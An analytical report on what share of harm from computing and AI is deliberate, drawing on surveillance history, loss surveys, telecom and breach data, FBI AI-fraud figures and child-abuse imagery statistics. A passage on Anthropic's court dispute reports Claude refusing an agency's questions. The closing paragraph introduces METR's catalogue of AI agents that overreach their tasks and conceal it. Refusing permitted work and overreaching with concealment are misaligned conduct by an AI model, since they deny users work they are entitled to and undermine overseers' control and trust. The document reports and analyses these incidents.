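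In 2021 a group of news organisations led by the non-profit Forbidden Stories published an investigation based on a leaked list of more than 50,000 phone numbers, including those of journalists, activists and politicians. The reporters believed that NSO's clients had picked the numbers as possible targets, which NSO denied. Amnesty International examined 67 of the phones and found signs of infection or attempted infection on 37. WhatsApp sued NSO over attacks on about 1,400 devices in 2019, and a US court found the company liable in December 2024. These figures measure different things, and none is a count of the people governments spied on.

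### How data gathered for one purpose serves another

Most of the work in the Dutch and American systems was collecting the data. The Dutch state had spent years building a register of everybody, and making a special register of Jews then took only a decision and some clerical work. The Census Bureau had counted the whole country in 1940, and three years later it could list people by ancestry in a week. Reading the terms before answering can't protect people, because the later purpose doesn't exist yet. Pegasus gathers fresh data from each target instead, but a government that buys it to catch drug traffickers can use it against a journalist without buying anything new.

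The operator also controls the record of what it has done. The Census Bureau's own files had no trace of the 1943 disclosure, and Seltzer and Anderson found the memos only because the chief clerk of the Commerce Department had kept copies. The evidence against Pegasus came from victims' phones, a leak and WhatsApp, not from the governments that used it. The IRS figures are much better than the rest because the agency was checking on its clerks and had its own reasons to catch them, while the NSA had no comparable reason to report itself.

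Seltzer and Anderson think the surest protection is never to collect or keep data that tie a person to a vulnerable group. Dutch authorities removed religion from both the census and the population register soon after the war. But some groups that have suffered discrimination want governments to record race or ethnicity, because programmes to redress it depend on the numbers. Legal guarantees of confidentiality have fewer drawbacks and work well in normal times, but governments set them aside when they think the country is in danger. The director of the Census Bureau was willing to ignore the law for the defence authorities even before Congress began work on changing it.

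### AI in surveillance, 2025 and 2026

The NSA's analysts could read only a limited number of telegrams. A language model can read, translate and summarise messages at a small fraction of the cost, so a state can search collections it previously lacked the staff to examine. Some writers fear that this capacity could help a small group seize power. The public evidence so far is narrower than that fear and comes from developers, journalists and one court case.

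OpenAI's threat report of October 2025 describes accounts, apparently linked to Chinese government bodies, whose users asked ChatGPT for help with plans to monitor social media. One user wanted a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records to warn of trips by Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, whom the authorities considered high-risk. OpenAI banned the accounts. The requests are good evidence that someone wanted these systems, but not that anyone built them. Reports of this kind also miss any state that runs an openly available model on its own machines, because the developer can't see how the model is used there.

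Independent reporting has exposed surveillance that a supplier had missed. In August 2025 *The Guardian*, *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft had said in May that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its products to harm people in Gaza. In September, after a new review supported parts of the reporting, Microsoft cut off some storage and AI services to a unit in Israel's defence ministry.

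The developer Anthropic and the US defence department, now called the Department of War, are in dispute over who sets the limits on the department's use of Anthropic's model, Claude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the chronology from the court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited the use of Claude for "mass surveillance of Americans" and for "lethal autonomous warfare". In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic until the 27th to accept such a term, and it refused on the 26th. On 3 March he declared that Claude presented a significant supply chain risk, and the department then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

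Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. In August a federal judge in California struck down one designation, calling it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains the difference: the law in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" may compromise a system, while the law in the Washington case covers "any person". The majority read the Washington law as requiring no hostile intent.

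The majority's reasons concerned reliability more than surveillance. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes two incidents that the court relied on. Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had objected to a possible operation as a breach of its terms. The department feared deaths if the model refused to cooperate during a live operation. Another law firm's account, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), adds that Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and that the government had abandoned its claim that the company could manipulate the model after deployment. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks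 D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, with the court still undecided, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would agree to a rehearing.

None of this shows that the department has used Claude to watch Americans, or that it planned to. A military customer can object to a supplier's veto on principle, and a model that stops work mid-operation is dangerous. But National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out that the ruling may let the government use the law against domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. A developer that forbids mass surveillance in its contracts therefore risks losing defence work, which gives it a financial reason to drop one of the few checks on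 surveillance that come from outside the state.

### Why this harm is hard to count

Most people never learn that someone has searched for them. Even the 1997 browsing law required the government to notify taxpayers only when it brought criminal charges against the employee, which prosecutors almost never did. The Census Bureau's list went undiscovered for 64 years, so any count made before 2007 would have missed it. Counts will always understate misuse in recent years, and the most secretive states will appear to have the least.

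The expected loss formula also fits these cases badly. Most of a fraudster's many attempts fail, but a government that searches its own files succeeds nearly every time. The loss is seldom financial, and according to NIST's handbook, the size and social cost of the threat to privacy were difficult to gauge. Analysts also have to choose whom to count. The harm of the Dutch register could cover everyone in it, everyone on the special registers or everyone who died, and nobody can say how many of the dead would have survived without it. Developers' risk frameworks mostly leave out surveillance, which is easy to omit because its harm has no agreed unit.

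### Is lawful surveillance misuse?

Defenders of state surveillance can argue, with some force, that lawful surveillance isn't misuse. Police who tap a kidnapper's phone with a warrant are doing what the public wants, and that shouldn't be counted as harm. Legislatures and courts also have a better claim than software companies to decide what a government may do, and an analyst who ignores the law may end up counting whatever surveillance they dislike as misuse.

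But the reply assumes that the operator doesn't influence the law, and the census case shows that it may. The 1943 disclosure was legal because the Second War Powers Act of March 1942 had suspended the confidentiality of census data. The Census Bureau had itself helped lobby Congress for that Act, according to research by Seltzer and Anderson reported in the Los Angeles Times (2007). The provision expired in 1947, so disclosing the same list would have been illegal in 1941 and again in 1948, though the effect on the people listed would have been the same. An "any lawful use" clause has the same weakness, because it permits more whenever the government persuades a legislature to loosen the law.

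Under the broad definition, an act is misuse if the person intends harm or knowingly does wrong for gain, whether or not the act is legal. Lentz therefore misused the Dutch register, but Methorst did not, and the kidnapper's tap was not misuse either. Dedrick is a harder case because he may have believed he was protecting the country. But the programme he served existed to take people from their homes because of their ancestry, so the harm was its purpose, not a side effect.

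This test requires moral judgement, and analysts will disagree about cases such as the bulk collection of phone records under a court order. They can limit the effect of this disagreement by publishing two totals, one with lawful surveillance and one without.

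## How much of the past harm from computing was deliberate?

Published figures for the deliberate share of harm from computing range from under 2% to over 90%, mostly because the sources set out to measure different things. Researchers, insurers and regulators have measured harm in money, incidents, hours of lost service and deaths, but the figures leave out almost all harm from state surveillance.

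### Money

A much-quoted answer came from Robert Courtney, a security consultant formerly at IBM, who ran a long survey of computer-related losses. NIST printed his breakdown in its 1995 handbook:

- 65%: errors and omissions
- 13%: dishonest employees
- 6%: disgruntled employees
- 8%: loss of power, communications and other supporting services, including through fire, flood and strikes
- 5%: water damage unrelated to fires and floods
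- under 3%: outsiders, including spies and the authors of viruses

Employees who acted on purpose therefore caused 19% of the losses, and adding outsiders brings the deliberate share to at most 22%. Courtney found about the same proportion of errors in companies and public bodies. However, the handbook doesn't give the period covered, the sample size or the method for valuing losses. NIST itself warned that precise estimates were impossible, because victims never discover many losses and hide others to avoid bad publicity.

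The largest category also includes both errors that cause damage directly, such as a clerk deleting a file, and errors that make it possible for somebody else to cause damage. In 1988, federal auditors examined ten mainframe sites and found that installation or maintenance errors had created significant security weaknesses at all of them. If a thief had exploited one of those weaknesses, Courtney could have counted the loss under either errors or dishonesty.

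French insurance figures give a very different split. Butler Cox Foundation's *Systems Security* (1990), which a London consultancy wrote for its corporate members, uses data for 1988 from an insurance organisation called APSAIRD. Errors caused 21,000 loss events, accidents such as fires and floods caused 10,600, and deliberate acts caused 1,400. Deliberate acts were thus about 4% of events, but they accounted for some 50% of the money lost, against 24% for errors. The losses came to FFr 8,130 million in total, which gives these averages:

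deliberate acts: 50% × FFr 8,130 million ÷ 1,400 = about FFr 2.9 million each

errors: 24% × FFr 8,130 million ÷ 21,000 = about FFr 93,000 each

A deliberate act therefore cost about 31 times as much as an error on average. This may be partly because thieves choose targets with a lot of money, whereas a typing mistake damages whatever record the clerk has open. Firms may also have reported only large thefts and kept quiet about small ones, which would raise the average for deliberate acts.

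Courtney's figure of about a fifth and the French figure of a half are both shares of the money lost, and they come from roughly the same years. The difference may be due to insurance, because firms don't usually claim for the hours staff spend correcting wrong entries. APSAIRD could therefore have missed many small errors that a survey of organisations could have picked up. The Butler Cox Foundation thought the French figures were reasonably indicative of other European countries but had no comparable numbers to test this.

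The growth of the totals also doesn't measure how fast deliberate harm was growing. APSAIRD's total rose by 560% between 1984 and 1988, but Butler Cox Foundation attributed most of this to a wider definition, with more losses counted as computer-related as more business went through computers. In the United States, where the definition had settled earlier, losses only doubled or tripled over a similar period.

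### Deaths

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1994) estimated in *Computer-Related Accidental Death* that accidents involving computers had killed about 1,100 people worldwide, plus or minus 1,000, by the end of 1992. Few of these deaths came from a design fault alone. He attributed over 90% of them to failures in the interaction between people and computers, about 4% to physical faults and about 3% to software errors.

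Of the 30 or so deaths from software errors, 28 were American soldiers killed by an Iraqi missile in Saudi Arabia in 1991. A timing error had stopped a Patriot missile battery from intercepting it. The others were patients treated with the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) documents six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. The Patriot case fits awkwardly in a list of accidents because Iraq fired its missile deliberately.

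MacKenzie's study covers only accidents, and nobody has made a matching count of deliberate deaths, so we can't calculate what share of deaths were deliberate. That share would depend almost entirely on which deaths were counted. Guided weapons rely on computers and have killed far more than 1,100 people, so most deaths in a total that included warfare would be deliberate. In civilian life, accidents have probably killed more people than misuse has, though this is a judgement based on known cases.

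Accidental deaths are also hard to count. The official reporting system for British hospitals recorded 10,800 events a year that caused patients serious harm or death. A Gresham College lecture on computer-related harm in healthcare (2018) estimated that the true number was higher, because staff fail to report many events. These figures cover every cause, and nobody knows how often a computer was involved. If computers were involved in even 1% of the recorded events, that would be 108 cases a year in one country, many of them unknown to anyone compiling a list from newspapers and accident reports.

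A few disasters can dominate a count of deaths. Two air crashes account for 384 of the 397 deaths in six events between 1995 and 2003 listed by the trade magazine Baseline. Software played only a partial role in both crashes. According to the list, a radar could have prevented the larger crash but had software problems. A jury found the maker of the flight-management system 17% responsible for the other.

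### Telecom outages

Since 2012 the European Union's cybersecurity agency has collected reports of major telecom incidents from national regulators. Operators must report large outages whatever the cause, so these data allow a fairer comparison of malicious and accidental outages than most. The agency measures outages in user hours, the number of users affected multiplied by the hours each lost. The table combines figures from *Telecom Security Incidents 2020* (Gogou and Dekker, 2021), *Telecom Security Incidents 2022* (Lule, 2024) and *Telecom Security Incidents 2024* (Naydenov, Rodrigues Carvalho and Taurins, 2025).

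| Year | Incidents | Malicious share of incidents | User hours lost to malicious acts | All user hours lost | Malicious share of user hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 170 | 4% | 13 million | 841 million | 1.5% |
| 2021 | 168 | 8% | 70 million | 5,106 million | 1.4% |
| 2022 | 155 | 6% | 435 million | 11,209 million | 3.9% |
| 2023 | 156 | 10% | 214 million | 3,906 million | 5.5% |
| 2024 | 188 | 8% | 184 million | 1,743 million | 10.6% |

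Between 2020 and 2022, the hours lost to malicious acts rose 33-fold and total hours lost rose 13-fold, so the malicious share grew about 2.5-fold. The total rose mainly because regulators had started to report outages of messaging services such as WhatsApp, which have very many users. After 2022, malicious hours fell by more than half, but the total fell faster, so the malicious share kept rising.

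Very little of this was misuse of a computer. In 2024, arson accounted for 93 million lost user hours, cable cutting for 61 million and cable theft for 30 million, which make up the whole 184 million. Someone who burns down a phone mast intends harm and damages a computer system, but doesn't use a computer to do it. In 2022, operators reported five denial-of-service attacks, in which attackers flood a system with traffic until it stops responding. These caused about 1 million of the 435 million lost user hours. From 2012 to 2024, denial-of-service attacks made up nearly half of the malicious incidents, and the exploitation of software weaknesses made up 2%.

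Natural disasters caused the most lost user hours in 2024, at 605 million, and floods contributed to 318 million of those. System failures led to 548 million lost hours and human errors to 402 million. The average malicious incident caused about 12 million lost hours, more than the average system failure (5 million) but about the same as the average human error.

### Data breaches

Most recorded data breaches, by contrast, are deliberate. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, in which someone definitely obtained data without authorisation, in 145 countries between October 2024 and November 2025. "Miscellaneous errors", such as accidentally leaving a database open to the internet, accounted for 25% of breaches in the 2024 edition, 12% in 2025 and 8% in 2026. System intrusions, in which attackers break in through several steps and often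 plant ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays), rose from 36% to 61% over the same editions.

Errors made up 8% of breaches in the 2026 edition, so if all the others were deliberate, the deliberate share was 92%. The share of errors was down from 12% in the 2025 edition, but the number of recorded errors rose from about 1,500 of 12,195 breaches to about 1,800 of 22,000. Their share fell because the number of recorded attacks grew much faster.

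The same figures suggest a shift from insiders to outsiders. Courtney attributed 19% of losses to employees acting on purpose and under 3% to outsiders. In Verizon's 2026 breach data, deliberate abuse of access by insiders made up 3% of breaches, while outsiders were behind 88% of breaches in finance and 95% in manufacturing. Courtney measured money and Verizon counts breaches, but that difference alone is unlikely to explain such a large change. The spread of networks is a more likely cause.

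### The figures side by side

A collection can also be designed to include only hostile acts. ENISA (2025), the European agency that publishes the telecom series, based its yearly overview of cyber threats on nearly 4,900 incidents selected by its analysts. The overview is about adversaries, so it excludes accidents.

| Source | Period | Population | Unit | Deliberate share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
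| NIST, from Courtney's survey | Up to about 1991, start not given | Public and private organisations | Money lost | 19–22% |
| Butler Cox Foundation | 1988 | France | Loss events | 4% |
| Butler Cox Foundation | 1988 | France | Money lost | About 50% |
| MacKenzie | To the end of 1992 | Worldwide | Accidental deaths | None, by definition |
| Naydenov and colleagues | 2012–2024 | Major telecom incidents in Europe | Incidents | 6% |
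| Naydenov and colleagues | 2024 | Major telecom incidents in Europe | User hours | 10.6% |
| Verizon | October 2024 to November 2025 | Cases from almost 100 contributors | Confirmed data breaches | Up to 92% |
| ENISA | July 2024 to June 2025 | European Union | Selected hostile incidents | All, by selection |

The 4% from France and Verizon's 92% are both real figures, so someone could play misuse down or up by choosing which one to quote. Neither is a share of all harm from computing, and averaging the rows would be meaningless because they count different things.

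In the French data, deliberate acts made up 4% of events but about 50% of the money lost. The choice of measure therefore matters for planning. A manager who wants fewer interruptions should work on errors, while an insurer who wants to pay out less has at least as much reason to work on fraud and sabotage.

### Who collects the cases

The European agency keeps two lists of telecom incidents, which show how much the results depend on who collects the data. *2024 Telecommunications Cyber Threat Overview* (Boutemeur, 2025) counts 30 cybersecurity incidents that the agency found in public sources for 2024, when spies, criminal gangs and politically motivated hackers were active against the sector. The other list has 188 incidents that regulators reported for the same year, of which 15 were malicious.

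Merging the two lists raises the malicious share well above the 8% from the regulators' list alone. If the lists have no cases in common, 45 of 218 incidents are malicious, or 21%. If all 15 malicious incidents on the regulators' list also appear among the other list's 30, the share is 30 of 203, or 15%. The regulators' list normally omits spies who copy call records without interrupting service, because they cause no outage. Gogou and Dekker point out that it also leaves out small denial-of-service attacks and SIM swapping, in which a fraudster takes over someone's phone number.

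Contributors to Verizon's breach report include firms that investigate intrusions, police forces and cyber insurers. Companies call them after an attack, but are less likely to when an employee has emailed a spreadsheet to the wrong address. The 2024 edition had an unusually high share of breaches caused by errors, which its editors explained by saying they had added several bodies that collect legally required breach notifications. They said this supported their suspicion that errors are more common than press coverage and investigators' caseloads suggest. Some of the change in shares between editions may therefore come from changes in who contributed cases.

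Collections of anecdotes have a similar problem, as critics found with Parker's case file. The computer scientist Peter Neumann has collected reports of computer mishaps for decades, many of them from readers of an online forum. His index, SRI International's *Illustrative Risks to the Public*, lists accidental financial losses and outages separately from fraud and other intentional losses. Counting the entries in each list would mostly measure what readers thought was worth sending in.

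The stories still show how similar the effects of accidents and attacks can be. According to *Computer-Related Risks* (Neumann, 1999), an operator at the satellite company SpaceCom left out one keystroke in September 1995 and disabled millions of pagers across the United States. Engineers had to reprogram each satellite receiver by hand. That February, unknown attackers had cut seven fibre-optic cables near Frankfurt airport, interrupting about 15,000 telephone lines and delaying Lufthansa flights. Neither pager owners nor passengers could have told from the disruption whether it was deliberate.

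### Errors in loss surveys

Many large estimates of the cost of cybercrime come from surveys that ask people what they lost. In *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011), Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research argued that one or two answers can dominate such an estimate. Researchers multiply the average loss per respondent by the population, which also multiplies any mistake.

For example, suppose researchers survey 1,000 people from a population of 200 million. Ten of them lost $200 each, and the rest lost nothing. The average loss is $2, so the national estimate is $400 million. Now suppose one of the others actually lost $500 but writes down $50,000 by mistake. That answer adds $50 to the average and $10 billion to the national estimate, about 96% of the new total of $10.4 billion.

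Florêncio and Herley pointed out that errors in surveys of losses don't cancel as they partly do in opinion polls, where some people tick "yes" by mistake and others tick "no". People can exaggerate a loss without limit, but nobody can report one below zero, so someone who forgets a $200 loss lowers the total by only $200. Even careful surveys can have this problem. In a 2006 survey of identity theft for the US Federal Trade Commission, researchers discarded two unreliable answers that would have added about $37 billion to the national estimate and roughly tripled it.

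Surveys can underestimate losses as well as exaggerate them. Suppose that one person in 10,000 loses $50,000, for a national loss of $1 billion. A survey of 1,000 people has about a 90% chance of including none of these victims and missing the entire loss. The other 10% of surveys would include at least one victim and estimate a loss of $10 billion or more. Most estimates would therefore be far too low and a few would be far too high, and the high ones are more newsworthy. Discarding every large answer would remove the real victims along with the mistakes.

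These errors affect the comparison with accidents because researchers run many surveys about crime and very few about losses from typing mistakes or failed updates. An inflated crime estimate therefore often has no accident estimate to compare it with. Courtney's survey was unusual in covering both, which is one reason people kept quoting it despite its missing details.

### NotPetya and CrowdStrike

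Even with perfectly accurate records, the split between deliberate and accidental harm would be unstable, because a few very large events cause much of the loss from computing. In the telecom series, the worst events of recent years were accidental. Faulty software updates caused 76% of the user hours lost in 2022 (8,527 million of 11,209 million) and 70% of those lost in 2023 (2,731 million of 3,906 million). A large attack in either year could have reversed the split.

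NotPetya was a destructive program that Russian military intelligence released in June 2017, according to the American and British governments. The attackers broke into the company behind M.E.Doc, accounting software that many businesses in Ukraine used to file taxes, and sent NotPetya to its customers through the software's update system. Once inside a network, NotPetya stole passwords and exploited a weakness in Windows to reach other machines. It then scrambled their contents and demanded a ransom, though it had no working way to restore the data. It spread from the Ukrainian offices of international companies to their networks elsewhere. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers.

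CrowdStrike, an American security company, caused the other event by mistake. On 19 July 2024 it sent its customers a faulty configuration file for software that runs deep inside Windows to detect attacks. The file made the software look for a 21st input when it had received only 20, so the software read memory it should not have touched and Windows crashed. Many machines crashed again each time they restarted, so technicians had to repair them one at a time. Microsoft estimated that the faulty file affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included computers at airlines, banks and hospitals.

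The usual estimate of NotPetya's damage is $10 billion worldwide. It came from the White House, and Tom Bossert, a former homeland security adviser to President Trump, confirmed it to Andy Greenberg for *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (2018). Greenberg also listed losses at six companies, including $870 million at the drug company Merck and $300 million at Maersk. Those six losses total about $2.3 billion, so more than three quarters of the $10 billion comes from an estimate whose method the government has not published.

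The usual figure for the CrowdStrike outage is $5.4 billion, which is Parametrix's estimate of the direct loss to the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. Parametrix expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of the loss. It sells insurance against computer outages, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but the figure isn't obviously too high, since Delta Air Lines alone claimed about $500 million.

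The CrowdStrike outage, an accident, may have cost as much as the NotPetya attack or more, but the available estimates differ too much in scope to tell. The $10 billion estimate for NotPetya is a worldwide total, while the $5.4 billion estimate for the outage leaves out smaller American firms, public bodies and nearly every company based abroad.

Either event could determine whether deliberate acts or accidents caused most of its year's losses. Suppose that in an ordinary year deliberate acts and accidents each cost $2 billion (an invented figure), so the deliberate share is 50%. Adding NotPetya raises it to $12 billion out of $14 billion, or 86%. Adding CrowdStrike instead lowers it to $2 billion out of $9.4 billion, or 21%. With only a few years of data, an analyst's estimate would depend mainly on which kind of disaster had happened most recently.

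Both events spread through update systems that customers trusted, and such systems can carry a mistake as far as an attack. CrowdStrike withdrew its file after 78 minutes and helped customers recover, and most of them still had their data. The attackers behind NotPetya, by contrast, designed it so that victims could not recover theirs. An attacker who controlled CrowdStrike's update system that morning could have wiped the same 8.5 million machines. The worst deliberate loss is therefore probably larger than the worst accidental loss of the same reach, though the record so far doesn't show that deliberate losses have been larger in total.

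## How much of the recorded harm from AI is deliberate?

About half of the incidents in the AI Incident Database were deliberate, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's online tracker, which classifies them with a language model. The tracker's largest risk category is malicious actors, ahead of AI system failures and limitations, and most of the malicious cases are fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. More incidents involve systems for making deepfake videos than systems for any other purpose.

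These shares are based on the number of incidents, so a small incident counts as much as a large one. Other sources measure stolen money, abusive images or the behaviour of AI agents. None of them can show what share of harm is deliberate, in most cases because they record only deliberate harm or only unintended harm.

### Counting incidents

The AI Incident Database's own breakdown, which also uses MIT's taxonomy and automatic labels, classifies 416 of 988 incidents (42%) as intentional. The tracker's figure of about half may differ because the tracker covers different incidents or uses a different version of the labelling software.

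Whether malicious use or system failure ranks first depends on how finely the incidents are divided. The database lists 283 incidents under malicious actors and 261 under system failures and limitations. Among the narrower subcategories, however, "lack of capability or robustness" is the largest with 253, followed by fraud with 193. The fraud subcategory includes cheating in education and making humiliating or sexual images of somebody. Another 84 malicious incidents concern disinformation, surveillance and influence campaigns. That leaves at most six for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, which dominate discussion of catastrophic misuse.

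Of the 416 intentional incidents, at least 133 fall outside the malicious category, which contains only 283 incidents. Some of these 133 probably involve companies that deliberately used AI in ways that invaded people's privacy or treated them unfairly. Counting only malicious incidents as deliberate harm would give a share of 29% instead of 42%.

The database lists AI as the main cause of 699 incidents and humans as the main cause of 281. These counts are compatible with a deliberate share of nearly half because the taxonomy records cause and intent separately. If a fraudster makes a fake video of a finance minister recommending a bogus investment, a labeller can enter both "AI" and "intentional", since the taxonomy lists producing harmful content as a harm caused by AI. But it also lists improper use of AI under human causes, so another labeller could enter "human" for the same video. The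 count of 699 is therefore a poor measure of how often machines were at fault.

The database relies on reports that members of the public and specialists choose to submit, many of them news stories. Reporters are more likely to cover the first deepfake of a famous politician than the thousandth cloned-voice call to an ordinary family, so routine fraud is probably underrepresented. Routine mistakes probably are too, because a person who takes the wrong tablets on a chatbot's advice may never trace the harm to that advice, and then no journalist will hear of it. Both gaps are large, and nobody knows which is larger, so press bias could have raised or lowered the recorded share of deliberate harm.

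Machine labelling is another source of error. The MIT AI Risk Repository reports that its software agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. That is a sensible test, but experts often disagree about intent, and the tracker's page gives no figure for how often. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, got much worse results when they used a small language model to sort discussions on criminal forums. About 80% of the threads it selected as relevant to AI-assisted coding were relevant, but it put almost all of those in the wrong subcategory. Their task was different and they had done less to refine the software, but the result is a reason to trust the broad division between intentional and unintentional harm more than finer distinctions.

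Random labelling errors would have only a modest effect on the headline share. If 40% of incidents were really intentional and the software got 10% of each group wrong, it would report 42%:

40% × 0.9 + 60% × 0.1 = 42%

Systematic errors could distort the results more. If the software tended to classify the harm in any deepfake story as deliberate, even without evidence of intent, the deliberate share would rise as deepfakes became more common in the news.

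### Fraud

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* contains the agency's first figures on AI-related losses. IC3 is the Internet Crime Complaint Center, which takes reports of online crime from the public. Of the 1,008,597 complaints it received in 2025, 22,364 mentioned AI. Those complaints reported losses of $893 million, out of $20.877 billion in total:

22,364 ÷ 1,008,597 = 2.2% of complaints

$893 million ÷ $20,877 million = 4.3% of losses

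The share varies a lot between types of crime.

| Type of crime | Complaints mentioning AI | Share of complaints of that type | Losses in those complaints | Share of losses of that type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | 0.5% | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | 574 | 1.2% | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 626 | 2.7% | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
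| Employment fraud | 691 | 2.8% | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
| Extortion | 1,764 | 2.0% | $2.9 million | 2.4% |
| Ransomware | 16 | 0.4% | $0 | 0% |
| All complaints | 22,364 | 2.2% | $893.3 million | 4.3% |

In business email compromise, a criminal poses as a manager or supplier to get a company to send money. The FBI's full breakdown by type of crime adds up to 13,496 complaints and $799 million, so a large part of the AI total is not classified by type.

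Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the losses in complaints that mention AI. These complaints involve about $40,000 on average, against $21,000 for complaints in general, mostly because a larger share of them concern investment fraud, which causes large losses with or without AI. For romance and confidence fraud, losses are smaller in the complaints that mention AI than in the rest. People aged 60 or over filed 14% of the AI complaints but reported 39% of the losses.

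The FBI puts losses from "distress" scams, in which a caller uses a cloned voice to pose as a relative, at over $5 million, less than 1% of the AI total. The share is small partly because each family has less to lose than an investor, and partly because many victims presumably feel too foolish to report the call.

These shares may be too low, because a case is counted only if the victim suspects AI and mentions it. Someone who spent months exchanging messages with an imaginary fund manager can't tell whether a person or a chatbot wrote them. The FBI notes that losses in investment complaints mentioning AI came to $632 million, while all investment losses exceeded $8 billion, and takes this as a sign that many victims don't realise how far AI is involved. That may well be true, but the gap is weak evidence for it, because it would look the same if the scammers in the other cases had used no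 AI.

The shares may also be too high. The FBI's "AI related" label means only that the complaint refers to artificial intelligence. The count could therefore include a victim of a fake fund that promised profits from an "AI trading program", even if the program never existed and the criminals wrote every word themselves. It could also include somebody who wrongly guessed that a stolen photograph was AI-generated. Taber's objection to Parker's case file applies here too. A lower bound has to consist of real cases, so $893 million isn't a lower bound on losses from AI-assisted crime.

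Even when criminals used AI, it may account for only part of the loss, since they might have stolen most of the money with messages written by hand. The FBI's figures have no baseline for estimating how much AI added.

The totals for earlier years offer a rough check. Losses reported to IC3 grew from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, an average of 57% a year. Chatbots can have contributed very little to that growth, because OpenAI released ChatGPT only in November 2022. From 2022 to 2025, losses grew by 27% a year. The totals therefore show no acceleration for AI to explain, though AI may still have added a lot to losses that might otherwise have levelled off.

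### Sexual images

Financial loss is a poor measure of some of the worst deliberate harm. The FBI recorded 214 AI-related complaints involving the sexual abuse or exploitation of children. Losses in those complaints totaled $9,866, an average of about $46 each.

In 2025, analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and has it removed, assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic depictions of child sexual abuse (IWF, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse*, 2026). Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 in 2024. The analysts placed 65% of the videos in the most severe category under British law, which includes penetration and sadism. Girls appeared in 97% of the illegal AI images.

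The charity's figure of a 26,385% rise in videos is correct, but the number started near zero. Images and videos together rose by only 14%, according to the IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). If both years used the same definitions, the number of still images the charity assessed fell from about 7,000 in 2024 to about 4,600 in 2025. Offenders may have switched from stills to videos as the video tools improved, or analysts may have come across fewer large collections of stills.

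Still images then increased sharply. The IWF warned about faked pictures of children in August 2026, and its half-year figures later showed more AI images in six months than in all of 2025. IWF (2026) mentions some images of children under two. The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) gives the number as 6,310, 40% more than the total for 2025. Because the new count covers only half a year, the monthly rate was nearly three times that of 2025 and less than twice that of 2024.

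AI material still accounts for a small share of the IWF's reports of child sexual abuse imagery. The IWF received 491 reports containing realistic AI-generated abuse in 2025, up from 193 the year before (The Independent, *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%*, 2026). Its staff confirmed 312,030 reports of child sexual abuse imagery of all kinds in 2025 (The Independent, *Criminals using AI to create ‘frightening’ number of child sexual abuse videos*, 2026). The AI share was therefore about 0.16% of reports, but the share of images could be quite different because one report can cover a single picture or a large collection.

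These numbers depend on what the analysts look for and what they can recognise. The charity reports that its analysts often identify an image as synthetic only because they already know the real victim whose likeness it uses, so they will have classed some AI images as photographs. The count may also rise because analysts search more.

AI-generated images of child sexual abuse harm real children. Offenders train image models on photographs of real abuse, which exploits the same children again, and they make new images from ordinary pictures of children they know. In Britain, children can ask a service called Report Remove to block sexual images of themselves. It received 420 reports of apparently faked or altered images in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. The IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) counts images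 altered without AI in these figures. The technology can also protect offenders in court, where some have claimed that genuine evidence of abuse was generated by AI and shows no real child.

The evidence on adults is much poorer. In early 2026, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to turn photographs of real women and children into sexual images. X then restricted the editing of pictures of people in revealing clothes, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation. Hughes and colleagues point out that the chatbot's makers had promoted its ability to produce sexual content with few restrictions, so abusers needed no special skill. The AI Incident Database might record all of this as one or a few incidents under "fraud, scams and targeted manipulation", although thousands of people could have been victims.

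### Harm that nobody intended

METR is an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which AI agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. (An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks, such as writing and running code, with little supervision.) METR scores each case for overreach (how far the agent went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to hide this).

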